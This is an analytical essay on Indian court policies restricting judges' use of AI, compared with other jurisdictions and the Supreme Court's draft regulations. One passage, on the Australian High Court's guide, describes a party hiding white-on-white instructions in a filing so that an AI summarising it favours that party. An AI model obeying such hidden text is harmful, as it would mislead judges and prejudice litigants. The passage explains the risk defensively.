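Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual case for replacing flawed humans with machines leaves out. Indian criminal procedure allows for such considerations. A sessions judge must normally hear a convicted person on the sentence before passing it. A woman might explain that her children have nobody else, or a young man that he has repaid what he stole, and the judge may impose a lighter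 sentence than the crime would ordinarily deserve.

Volokh answers that a defendant needs a compassionate judgment, whether or not the judge feels compassion. His panel could choose the program whose decisions it found most compassionate. The statute already provides for some compassion, and a program could apply it. For certain grave offences, a court that would normally refuse bail can grant it if the accused is sick or infirm. A program would do worse with a hardship that nobody had foreseen. Mercy may also mean something different when a person who could have been harsh chooses not to be, and a panel that reads only the opinions can't test for that.

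Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't support a right to a human judge. This does little to weaken the case for the ban, because a court may want to leave room for mercy without owing it to anyone. His evidence about discretion is a bigger problem. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Discretion allows judges to be harsh as well as merciful, and defendants can't choose their judge. Huq also suggests that some people may find it less humiliating to be assessed by a machine than by a powerful stranger in a crowded courtroom.

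Even at its strongest, the argument from mercy covers only part of a court's work. It supports keeping AI out of decisions on sentencing and discretionary bail, but it hardly applies to a dispute over an unpaid invoice. It also gives little reason to forbid drafting help once the judge has heard the defendant and decided the sentence.

### Do people think AI judges are less fair?

According to LiveLaw, Chief Justice Agarwal said the Policy was meant to protect public trust. Volokh accepts that public hostility, even if irrational, might be reason enough to refuse AI judges. Yuval Shany (2023) also gives public opinion a role, finding that new human rights have gained recognition partly through broad political support, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

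Chen and colleagues tested these attitudes in two American experiments. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 participants each read about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, refused bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided.

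The gap was about 0.35 points for the camera refund and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. It was larger for the sentence, as the argument from mercy implies, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. Participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human judge. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, with no clear difference in either gain between the judge and the algorithm. The two gains together are about as large as the gap, so people would rate an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human judge who offered neither.

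That comparison favours AI too much to apply to an Indian court, where judges ordinarily hear the parties and give reasons. With a hearing, the human judge scored about 4.9 and the algorithm 4.3, which is lower than the 4.6 the human judge scored without a hearing.

The participants' explanations fit the High Court's principle less well. The gap came more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it couldn't understand John or hear him out. If so, the gap may shrink as people see AI perform well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly suggests that the public may one day demand AI decisions. But Chen and colleagues' analysis of these explanations rests on an assumption they call strong and impossible to verify, and both experiments took place before ChatGPT was released.

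The preference for human judges is weaker in some groups than in others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges, but more approval of them among racial and ethnic minorities. People who expect prejudice from a human judge may have less to lose from being judged by AI. Something similar could be true of Dalits or Muslims in Gujarat, but an American survey can't establish that.

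These results all concern AI that decides alone, and people seem to mind AI much less when a person stays involved. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to assess decisions by a human, an AI or both together. Full automation lowered perceived fairness, but having a human and an AI decide together might preserve trust. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the much larger study of human review by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. Public opinion therefore supports banning AI from deciding cases far more strongly than it supports banning AI drafts that a judge reviews.

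The participants in these experiments read about somebody else's case, and the researchers told them who had decided it. A litigant who loses a home and later discovers that the judge used an undisclosed AI draft might react very differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of British evidence, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affect the people whose own cases go through them.

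## How do other courts draw the line?

Almost every court that has published rules on AI forbids it to decide cases. Mehta and Nayak (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, describe a "clear consensus" that AI should assist judges and never adjudicate. Beyond that, courts mostly disagree, including over whether a judge may use AI to find the law, edit a draft or summarise a file, and over who should know about it. In India, a trial judge in Punjab may not ask a chatbot for a precedent, while one in Andhra Pradesh must give reasons for not dictating a judgment to an AI program.

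### Kerala controls the tool

India has no legislation on AI in courts, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, so each High Court has been free to write its own rules. The Kerala High Court was the first to do so, in July 2025, with a policy for trial judges, their staff, interns and law clerks. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* sets out the policy's ten guidelines.

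Kerala mainly restricts which AI tools judges and staff may use, while Gujarat mainly restricts the tasks they may use AI for. In Kerala, they may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved, and only for the purposes the tools were provided for. They should avoid all other cloud-based services, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A judge in Kerala should therefore not ask a free chatbot for the time limit for suing on an unpaid loan, even though the question reveals nothing about any case.

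In Gujarat, clause 9.2 of the Policy allows that question because it permits public AI tools for general research. The Policy's introduction, as TaxGuru reprinted it, conflicts with this by confining research to tools "defined by the High Court" and calling any other external tool intolerable. Clause 9.2 is probably the better guide because it deals specifically with public AI tools.

Kerala's wording on drafting is narrower than Gujarat's. It forbids using AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment". A judge who has already decided to refuse bail and has a program write up the reasons could argue that AI did not help them arrive at anything. The rest of the guideline suggests a wider ban, since it makes the judge fully responsible for every part of an order, and Bar and Bench summed it up in a headline as "no AI for judgments". The question is less urgent because a judge can't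 lawfully use a drafting program until one of the two courts approves it.

Kerala requires much more detailed records than Gujarat. Its courts must keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, including which tool was used and how a person checked the result. Gujarat requires a record only for research notes, bench memos and legal briefs. Kerala's judges must also report any error in an approved tool to the principal district court, which forwards the report to the High Court's IT department. If a translation program keeps omitting the word "not", the IT department can warn courts across the state after the first report, whereas each court in Gujarat might have to discover the fault for itself.

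The audit may be too broad to work well. Kerala's guidelines count legal databases as AI tools if they use AI to summarise or refine search results, so a busy judge might have to log dozens of routine searches a week. Judges who find that pointless may stop logging anything, including the uses the High Court most needs to know about.

Kerala also makes AI training compulsory, while Gujarat's High Court only promises to facilitate it. Breaching Kerala's policy can lead to disciplinary action, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*. But the policy does not bind Kerala's High Court judges. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) calls this omission curious, since judges at that level have been experimenting with AI too. Gujarat's Policy probably also leaves out High Court judges, though it covers the High Court's staff.

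### Compulsory transcription

Two months after adopting its policy, the Kerala High Court ordered every trial court in the state to record witness testimony with Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool, starting on 1 November 2025. Until then, judges wrote it down themselves or had a typist do it. If the tool fails, a court may ask to use another, but only one that the High Court's IT directorate has approved.

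Bar and Bench listed two further directions that have no equivalent in Gujarat. Courts must upload signed testimony to the case management system, once that becomes possible, so that the parties and their lawyers can read it on their dashboards. A lawyer who remembers the witness saying "fifteen thousand" can then see that the program typed "fifty". Officials in each district must also report every month on how each court records testimony. This kind of monitoring is much easier when judges must use a tool than when they are forbidden to use it.

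The directions contain no exception for witnesses' names in criminal cases or for medical evidence. Gujarat prohibits entering either into even an approved enterprise tool, so such a tool cannot be used to transcribe much of an ordinary criminal trial.

Mehta and Nayak call Kerala's approach "proactive" and Gujarat's "markedly cautious". Those labels fit the two courts' attitudes to transcription well, but Kerala's rules on chatbots are more cautious than Gujarat's.

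Andhra Pradesh has gone further than Kerala. Its High Court's circular of 27 July, *Mandatory use of the Adalat.AI Platform for recording of court proceedings* (2026), required all trial judges to use the same tool from 1 October for dictating orders and judgments as well as recording testimony. The program has one mode for the courtroom and another for judges dictating in chambers after hours. The High Court had first tried it for several months with junior civil judges in four districts.

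A judge may go back to the old method if the nature of a case makes the tool inappropriate, but must record the reasons. Gujarat's judges, by contrast, need the High Court's approval before they can use such a tool on a real case.

The Gujarat Policy leaves open whether dictating to a program counts as using AI for "order drafting". Under the Andhra Pradesh circular, the judge composes the order and the software types it, so dictation software replaces only the stenographer. This seems right in principle, provided the program types only what the judge said. A program that also tidied up the judge's sentences would raise all the problems of AI editing, and the circular does not address that possibility. It also does not require anyone to compare the typed text with the recording, whereas Gujarat requires a judicial officer to review and certify every AI transcript of a hearing.

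### A ban on research in Punjab and Haryana

On 6 April 2026, two days after Gujarat launched its Policy, the Punjab and Haryana High Court told the district judges of both states and Chandigarh to direct the judicial officers under them not to use AI tools "for writing of judgments and legal research". The court's letter, quoted in ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026), adds that the High Court will view any violation "seriously".

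The letter's ban on research is stricter than anything in Gujarat's clause 7.2, and it rules out the use that judges seem to want most. Most of the prompts in the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT were research questions, and the ban would cover almost all of them. Read literally, it also covers tools other than chatbots, such as the AI search built into a commercial law database and perhaps the AI summary that now appears above ordinary search results.

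On other points the letter is looser than the Policy because it is so short. It does not mention translation, transcription, scheduling or the sorting of evidence. It covers judgments but does not expressly cover orders, so a judge could argue that it leaves out most bail rulings. It is addressed to judges and does not mention clerks who might do their research. The High Court presumably did not intend all these gaps, and a cautious judge would not rely on them.

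Such a short rule does have the advantage of being easier to apply. A judge in Punjab knows not to ask an AI tool about an eleven-month delay, whereas a judge in Gujarat has to work out whether the question is legal research or part of the decision.

The neighbouring High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh took a different approach two months later. According to LiveLaw's *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* (2026), it directed judicial officers to verify all AI-generated citations independently before using them in orders. Verma describes the directions as part of a judgment and binding throughout the territory. The court assumes that judges will use AI to look for precedents and regulates what they do with the results. A judge who finds a precedent with AI and then checks it carefully in the law reports therefore risks disciplinary action in Punjab but not in Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh.

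The High Courts of Delhi, Karnataka, Bombay, Madras and Orissa do not appear to have published a comparable policy.

### Two Australian answers on editing

The High Court of Australia is the country's highest court, like India's Supreme Court. In February 2026 it adopted *A Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which applies to its Justices and their staff. The guide forbids only two uses of AI: drafting "the substantive reasoning of judgments", and any task that replaces judicial discretion or independent analysis.

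Justices and staff may use AI to summarise lengthy documents, do preliminary legal research, search large collections of documents, create timelines of events, and edit or proofread, as long as they check the results. The word "substantive" also leaves room for help with the less contentious parts of a judgment, such as the history of the proceedings. Gujarat's ban on "order drafting" in clause 8(1) does not include that word.

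Unlike Gujarat's Policy, which names no approved tool, the guide identifies Microsoft 365 Copilot as the only generative tool that meets the court's security requirements. It also describes the green shield icon that shows a session is secure. The court blocks public chatbots on its desktop and laptop computers but not on its iPads and phones, where users must not enter confidential information into them.

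The High Court of Australia also warns about a danger that Gujarat does not mention. A document may contain invisible instructions, for example in white text on a white page, that an AI system will read. A party could hide a sentence telling the program to describe its case as the stronger one. The guide recommends working directly with the source document. That is good advice, but it is in tension with the permission to summarise, since the point of a summary is to avoid reading everything. Hidden instructions are a better argument for Gujarat's ban on AI summaries of evidence than any the Gujarat High Court gave.

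Anyone who wants to use AI for a purpose outside the permitted list must define what would count as success, identify the risks and obtain formal approval. The court also wants to see how such uses compare with the traditional method in accuracy or time saved. If Gujarat tested AI sorting of exhibits this way, for instance, it could find out whether its fears were justified. But the guide doesn't require anyone to tell the parties about AI use, and it has no penalty clause.

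The Australian state of New South Wales is far stricter. Guidelines its Supreme Court published in November 2024 bar judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, assess or analyse evidence, or edit or proofread draft judgments. Judges also may not enter any part of a draft into a generative AI program.

The New South Wales rule avoids the difficulty with clause 7.3 of Gujarat's Policy, because judges never have to decide where polishing ends. But it also prevents them from using a program to correct their grammar, which may greatly help judges who write in a second language, as many in Gujarat do. Unlike New South Wales, the High Court of Australia accepts the risk that an edit will change the meaning. Neither court appears to have published evidence of how often edits do so.

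### Research, summaries and disclosure elsewhere

In England and Wales, the senior judiciary issues guidance rather than binding rules. Mehta and Nayak summarise the October 2025 version as requiring judges to keep confidential information out of public AI tools, check an answer's accuracy before relying on it, and take personal responsibility for what they produce.

The English guidance is nearly the reverse of Gujarat's Policy on two common tasks. It treats summarising long texts as a potentially useful application of AI but does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. Gujarat permits legal research and forbids summaries of testimony. One argument for the English position is that a judge can check a summary against the original document, but may waste time searching for a case that a chatbot invented. An argument for Gujarat's is that a false citation is easy to expose by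 looking it up, while a judge may not notice that a summary of testimony left out a sentence. The English view made more sense when chatbots answered from memory alone. The argument for Gujarat's view gets stronger as more research tools link each answer to the passage it relies on.

English judges have no general duty to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance applies that principle to AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, expects judges to be open about using AI and to explain how they used it. It took this position in ruling T-323 of 2024, which reviewed a case from Cartagena. In January 2023 a judge there had put questions to ChatGPT while dealing with an autistic child's claim for medical costs, and had printed the answers in his ruling. The court did not forbid judges to use AI, and it found that this judge had not handed the decision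 to the chatbot, because he had consulted it after reaching and justifying his conclusion.

The Colombian ruling therefore depends on when the judge consulted the chatbot, which matters for the anchoring effect too. But the order of events is hard to prove, because a judge who consulted the chatbot before deciding could write exactly the same judgment.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, allows judges to use generative AI to help draft decisions if they review the output and remain responsible for the decision. Under its Resolution 615 of 2025, judges may choose whether to mention this use in the decision, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. Mehta and Nayak add that a national platform, Sinapses, centralises the supervision and auditing of judicial AI. Brazil's automatic record doesn't depend on a judge's honesty or memory,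 as Gujarat's record does, but it can't capture a question typed into a personal phone.

Canada's rules focus on who makes the decision. The Canadian Judicial Council prohibits delegating decisions to AI, according to Mehta and Nayak. In December 2023, the Federal Court promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Unlike Gujarat's outright ban, that promise allows the court to use AI for this work later.

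The European Union regulates the software instead of the judge. Its AI Act of 2024 classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Suppliers must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Systems for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, do not count as high-risk. The suppliers' duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

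The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements, so a European court could lawfully use one to draft judgments for a judge to review, if national law allowed it. The legal research that Gujarat permits would fall under the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems if the court used a tool built for judges. A general chatbot fits the high-risk category less easily, because the classification depends on what the supplier intended the system to do.

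### Where Gujarat is strict and where it is not

The table compares Gujarat with the courts whose rules cover most of the same ground.

| Court | Deciding | Drafting and editing | Legal research | Record or disclosure | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Forbidden | Composing forbidden; editing allowed within limits | Allowed with checks | Record for research notes, memos and briefs | Misconduct |
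| Kerala | Forbidden | Composing probably forbidden; editing not mentioned | Approved tools only | Audit of every use | Possible discipline |
| Punjab and Haryana | Not mentioned separately | Writing judgments forbidden | Forbidden | None | "Viewed seriously" |
| High Court of Australia | Forbidden | Substantive reasoning forbidden; editing allowed | Preliminary research allowed | None | None stated |
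| New South Wales | Forbidden | Both forbidden | Allowed with caution | Research staff should tell the judge | None stated |
| England and Wales | Judge remains responsible | Left largely to the judge | Not recommended | No general duty | None stated |

Gujarat's ban on using AI to decide cases is common among courts, as are its rules on checking citations and protecting confidential files. Even its ban on AI-composed judgments has close parallels in Punjab and New South Wales. Gujarat is more lenient than New South Wales about editing with AI, and more lenient than Kerala about public chatbots.

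Gujarat's ban is unusually strict about evidence. The closest comparison is New South Wales, whose guidelines apply to trial judges and also bar the use of AI to analyse evidence. Gujarat's ban extends to sorting and organising it, so a clerk may not use AI to put exhibits in date order. The High Court of Australia lets its staff build a timeline with AI, though comparing it with Gujarat is slightly unfair because Australia's highest court mostly hears appeals, in which a lower court has already found the facts. Gujarat also bans using AI to correct an office note. None of the other courts' rules includes such a ban, and the High Court of Australia expressly allows staff to draft routine correspondence with AI.

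Gujarat also has the harshest rule on breaches, treating every violation as misconduct, however small. The Australian and English documents set no penalties. An Indian High Court controls the careers of the trial judges it writes rules for, whereas the High Court of Australia was writing partly for its own Justices, whom only the government and parliament together can remove. The lack of penalties therefore doesn't mean that the Australian and English courts care less about breaches.

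The most important thing missing from the Policy is a reliable record of AI use. In November 2025, five months before Gujarat acted, the Supreme Court of India's research centre published a white paper on AI in the courts. Its main recommendations, as listed by Mehta and Nayak, included personal responsibility, independent checks on AI output, secure in-house tools, and disclosure and audit trails. Gujarat adopted the first two in full but has no general audit, and litigants have no right to know that a judge used AI. Gujarat could fill part of this gap with an audit like Kerala's or an automatic log like Brazil's, without permitting anything it now forbids.

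The Policy also does not cover lawyers. According to Mehta and Nayak, Singapore's guide for court users makes whoever files a document responsible for the accuracy of any AI-generated material in it.

The High Court of Australia reviews its guide every year. The Gujarat High Court's Policy lists "regular review" among its objectives but sets no date for one, so it stays in force until that court revises it or a higher authority intervenes.

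## Would the Supreme Court's draft regulations displace the ban?

The Gujarat ban has no expiry date, but clause 13 makes the Policy subject to any "direction or circular" on AI from the Supreme Court or its e-Committee. In June 2026 the Supreme Court published the Draft Regulations, which favour wider use of AI in every Indian court. They are still a draft, so the ban stands. Even a final version probably wouldn't end it automatically, because each High Court's Chief Justice would choose when the rules take effect and the list of permitted uses doesn't include writing judgments.

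### From white paper to draft

The Supreme Court's November 2025 white paper on AI is non-binding research, but parts of it are much like the Policy. *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) puts over-reliance and "diminished human judgement" first among the risks. According to Mehta and Nayak, the paper treats hallucination as a danger India had already seen, citing an incident in a Karnataka trial court. But it also lists help with drafting "structured templates and summaries" among AI's potential uses and recommends introducing AI in phases.

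The Supreme Court's AI Committee wrote the Draft Regulations. Justice Narasimha chairs the committee, and LiveLaw named Justices Viswanathan and Bagchi as the other members. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) came out on 3 June, with comments on its 57 regulations due by 20 June. After requests for more time, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline to 15 July. The Gujarat High Court posted the extension notice on its website.

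The Supreme Court does not appear to have published a final version since. On 24 November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called the rules a draft.

### A presumption in favour of AI

The Draft Regulations take the opposite approach to the Gujarat High Court's "restrictive stance". Regulation 16 directs every court to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice or reduces delay, and creates a rebuttable presumption in favour of responsible adoption. A court that restricts a tool must record its reasons in writing, and the restriction must be reasonable and go only as far as the concern requires. Regulation 17, titled "Innovation over Restraint", adds that courts should prefer adoption to restraint when other things are equal.

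Some of Gujarat's prohibitions would pass that test more easily than others. The Policy gives written reasons for keeping AI out of judging, and a court could reasonably conclude that a judge's review is not enough of a safeguard when AI writes the judgment. The ban on correcting office notes would probably fail, since the High Court gives no reason for it. The ban on putting exhibits in date order would also be hard to defend, because it goes well beyond the concern about machines weighing evidence.

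The Draft Regulations permit less than their general principles suggest. Regulation 19 lists 11 kinds of permitted use, including legal research, translation, transcription, document summarisation and checking new filings for defects, but each needs prior written approval. For Gujarat's trial courts, that approval would come from an AI Committee of the Gujarat High Court, and the Chief Justice would choose the committee's judges. A civil judge who now asks a free chatbot about the time limit for a lawsuit, as clause 9.2 of the Policy allows, would have to stop unless the committee had approved that chatbot. On this point, the Draft Regulations are stricter than Gujarat's Policy and closer to Kerala's.

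Regulation 19's list of permitted uses doesn't include drafting judgments. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* says the draft permits "drafting assistance", but the only documents regulation 19 expressly lets AI generate are standard forms, notices, summonses and other administrative papers. Any unlisted use needs its own written approval, with reasons for granting or refusing it. An AI-written bail order would therefore remain prohibited in Gujarat unless the High Court's own committee approved it.

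### What the draft forbids outright

Regulation 20 forbids reaching a judicial outcome through an algorithm "alone" or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. AI may not adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, and its output on those questions is "advisory only". This wording implies that a judge may sometimes ask AI what sentence to pass, which clause 8(1) of the Policy forbids.

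But regulation 19 doesn't list advice on outcomes either, so a judge would need approval to ask for it. Regulation 16 also bars tools that predict how a dispute will end. A judge who asks what sentence would be proportionate wants advice, and one who asks what sentence an appeal court would uphold wants a prediction. A chatbot might well give the same answer to both questions, so the distinction would be hard to apply.

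The draft's strictest rule bans risk scores for any purpose, including predicting flight or reoffending, deciding bail and assessing the credibility of witnesses, and no authority may relax it. The Gujarat High Court already forbids all of these uses. If both sets of rules applied, a Gujarat court couldn't adopt a bail formula even if testing showed that it predicted who would flee better than judges do.

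Another part of regulation 20 could be almost as strict as Gujarat's ban. It prohibits any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, argues that current AI can't genuinely explain how it reaches its outputs. If that is right, regulation 20 rules out using generative AI to write judgments, even if a committee approves it.

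The draft's definition of "explainable" seems to allow an easier test. A system passes if, on request, it can explain its reasoning in terms a non-specialist understands. Any good chatbot can do that, but the explanation may be a plausible story composed afterwards. The definition refers to the process by which the system "arrived at" its output, which suggests the explanation must be true, but it doesn't say how anyone would check. Regulation 7 adds to the confusion by allowing opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny", a contradiction that SCAORA also pointed out, according to LiveLaw.

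### A register, disclosure and a remedy

The Draft Regulations would provide several things the Policy lacks. Under regulation 37, each court would keep a register of its approved AI systems, with their purposes, audits and recorded failures. The register would show that a court uses a particular translation program, but not which judge used it in which case. Litigants would depend on regulation 43 for that information. It would require courts to tell the parties when AI "materially assists" in work that may affect their proceedings, and to declare their own use of AI on a standard form.

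The Supreme Court hasn't published that form. Without it, nobody can tell whether a judge would have to declare using AI to correct a comma, or only more substantial uses, such as summarising the evidence. A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi pointed out the omission in its response to the consultation, and asked for another round of comments once the missing annexures were available. The response, *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Mishra, Narain and colleagues, also proposed that judges disclose what the AI had suggested and whether they had followed it, but not have to give reasons merely for departing from the suggestion.

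Regulation 52 lets a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI apply to the court where it happened, which can make whatever order it thinks fit. This remedy covers only the uses that regulation 20 prohibits. Suppose a sessions judge in Gujarat has a program write an order refusing bail, reads it carefully and signs it. The judge has broken clause 8(4) of the Policy, but a person made the final decision, so regulation 20 may not apply and the applicant may have no claim under regulation 52. Any application would also go to the judge's own court, and the draft doesn't require a different judge to hear it.

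The Policy is still stronger than the draft regulations on punishing judges. Regulation 21 of the draft lets the AI Committee suspend a system after a violation, but as Mishra and colleagues note, it provides for no action against the person responsible, and it doesn't specify who must report the violation. However, the draft covers people the Policy probably doesn't, because regulation 2 applies to the High Courts' own work as well as that of the trial courts and tribunals.

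### Which text would give way?

Under clause 13, Gujarat defers to the Supreme Court, but under regulation 1, the Draft Regulations take effect in a state only when the Chief Justice of its High Court issues a notification. Different provisions may start on different dates, and there is no deadline. Gujarat's Chief Justice could therefore bring in the register and the ban on risk scores next year, and the presumption in favour of AI later or never. Until the Chief Justice issues a notification, the regulations would have no force in Gujarat, so clause 13 would arguably not require Gujarat to follow them.

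A short circular would be a more direct way to displace the ban. If the e-Committee told High Courts to let judges use AI for first drafts, clause 13 would apply at once, and the Gujarat High Court would have little basis to object, since it wrote that condition. Justice Nath, who chaired the e-Committee when he unveiled the Policy, had reservations then about AI in adjudication.

Read literally, the Policy would keep its prohibitions in force even if a Supreme Court circular relaxed them, because clause 8 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Policy", including clause 13. But the High Court can hardly have meant to accept the Supreme Court's directions in clause 13 and defy them in clause 8. The preamble, in the text TaxGuru reprinted, also says that the Policy "shall be read together with" later Supreme Court circulars, which favours reconciling the texts where possible.

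Even if Gujarat adopted the regulations in full, its lawyers could argue that most of the ban survives. Regulation 54(4) provides that the regulations prevail over administrative instructions where the regulations give a person more protection. The Policy is such an instruction, but its ban on AI-written judgments arguably protects litigants more than the draft does, so regulation 54(4) wouldn't override it. Regulation 33 also lets a High Court's AI Committee issue local directions that are consistent with national minimum standards, and a stricter local rule is normally consistent with a minimum.

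The argument against the ban would rest on regulation 16. A restriction would breach that regulation if it went further than its stated concern requires, even if it met every minimum standard. The Chief Justice couldn't easily use regulation 56 to exempt the ban. That regulation allows a Chief Justice to relax parts of the regulations, but not in a way that violates the general principles in Chapter II, which include the presumption in favour of AI.

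The High Court could protect the ban by making it a formal rule of court under Article 227, with the Governor's approval. Regulation 54(3) preserves any obligation that the Constitution, a statute or "the rules of Court framed thereunder" imposes on judges, so a ban in that form would be much harder to displace than one in a policy.

The table shows the likely result if Gujarat brought every regulation into force and left the Policy as it is.

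| Use of AI | The Policy | The Draft Regulations | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a case without a judge | Forbidden | Forbidden | Ban survives |
| Scoring bail risk or credibility | Forbidden | Forbidden, with no exceptions | Ban survives and gets stronger |
| Advising on a decision or sentence | Forbidden | Not listed, so needs approval | Ban survives unless the High Court's committee approves the use |
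| Composing a judgment | Forbidden | Not listed, so needs approval | Same |
| Summarising testimony | Forbidden | Document summarisation listed, with approval | Ban open to challenge |
| Sorting exhibits | Forbidden | Not listed, so needs approval | Ban survives for now, but is hard to justify |
| Correcting office notes | Forbidden | Administrative uses encouraged, with approval | Ban probably falls |
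| General research on a public chatbot | Allowed | Needs an approved tool | Permission probably ends |

Regulation 8 would let an officer skip verifying AI output if the officer records the reasons in writing. The Policy has no such exception, and Gujarat would be wise to keep its stricter rule. In July 2026 the Supreme Court itself held that an order relying on fake precedents is no decision in law, so a judge who used the exception to leave a citation unchecked could have the whole order invalidated if the citation proved fake.

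### Can the Supreme Court bind a High Court this way?

Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, with the President's approval and subject to any law Parliament passes. The court made its 2013 rules under that power. The Draft Regulations are written to cover every court in the country, but they cite no power to make them. Within two weeks of their release, Dave (2026) asked in *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts* whether they could apply that widely.

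SCAORA thinks Article 145 can't support binding rules for the High Courts, which have their own rule-making powers. It also asked whether the draft relied on Article 142, under which the Supreme Court can make orders to do complete justice in a case before it, or only offered model standards. Mishra and colleagues likewise found no evident legal basis for a Supreme Court body to set "minimum mandatory standards" for all courts.

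An advocate writing in The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026) went further and argued that the rules should govern only the Supreme Court. The advocate quoted Chief Justice Surya Kant as saying that the Supreme Court is not a headmaster and must respect the High Courts' independent constitutional space. The Chief Justice seems to have been speaking about the High Courts in general, so his remark doesn't show that he doubts his own committee's draft.

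The drafters would probably answer by pointing to the start-date rule in regulation 1. If the Chief Justice of Gujarat brings the regulations into force, they arguably bind Gujarat's courts because the High Court has adopted them, and the limits of Article 145 matter much less. This argument works for the text that the High Court can read before it decides, but less well for later changes. Regulation 22 would create an Apex Body at the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice of India would nominate most of its members. Regulation 24 would let that body revise the minimum standards. A High Court that adopted the regulations would therefore be agreeing in advance to rules not yet written, and the draft has no procedure for withdrawing.

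The Supreme Court could avoid the dispute by laying down rules in a judgment, because the law it declares binds every court in India. Gujarat couldn't then choose its own start date. The Court could use the Vijayawada property case, where it has already asked for an expert committee on AI. But a judgment is poorly suited to creating registers, audits and committees, and because that case concerns fake citations, the rules might not cover AI drafting.

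Mishra and colleagues propose a more modest solution. The Supreme Court would make binding rules for itself under Article 145 and publish model rules that each High Court could adopt under its own powers, as the e-Committee did for live-streaming. That would be legally safer, but voluntary adoption can be slow. The Supreme Court opened the way to live-streaming in 2018, and *Governing AI In Indian Courts* (Singla, 2026) points out that several High Courts still don't allow it. Singla cites the Gujarat Policy as an example of the friction to come and sees no straightforward answer to which framework would prevail. If High Courts adopted model AI rules as slowly, Gujarat could keep its ban for years without openly defying the Supreme Court.

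Government funding and court software may have more influence on the ban than the Draft Regulations. According to The Week, the government has earmarked about 536 million rupees for AI and similar technology in the courts. If the national case-management system comes with built-in drafting tools, the High Court will have to decide whether to switch them off, whatever the status of the Draft Regulations.

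### Calls for more caution

Several of the published responses ask the Supreme Court to move closer to Gujarat's position. Bar and Bench reported that SCAORA wants a more precautionary approach in place of "innovation over restraint". SCAORA also wants courts to keep AI out of functions that directly affect litigants' rights until adequate safeguards are in place. Like Chief Justice Agarwal, it warns of automation bias, particularly among judges and staff with heavy workloads.

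SCAORA is more cautious than Gujarat about using AI for some administrative tasks. Gujarat allows AI to help with scheduling if a person approves the result. SCAORA argues that listing urgent cases and flagging defects in filings can seriously affect a litigant, even though courts class both as administration. If a program wrongly ranks a request to stop the demolition of a house as routine, the house may be torn down before a judge reads the file.

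Mishra and colleagues object that regulation 16 reverses the burden of proof, because a court needs written reasons to restrict AI but not to adopt it. That is true of the presumption itself, though regulation 19 requires reasons for approving an unlisted use such as judgment drafting. They also doubt that a human in the loop is enough, since people may come to accept AI output by default and give it unearned legitimacy. The Gujarat High Court evidently had a similar doubt when it banned AI-written judgments even with a judge's review. Mishra and colleagues would instead keep encouragement of AI as a general policy aim but not as a legal presumption, which would leave each High Court free to be as strict as Gujarat's or as permissive as it liked.

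SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence'* (2026) criticise the draft for not classifying AI tools by risk and not requiring a fresh review when a supplier updates a tool. Risk classes would help critics of Gujarat's ban more than its defenders, because they would separate a grammar checker from a program that proposes prison sentences. Clause 8 of the Policy bans the sentencing program and the use of a grammar checker on an office note in equally absolute terms, though clause 7.3 lets a judge use a grammar checker on a draft judgment.

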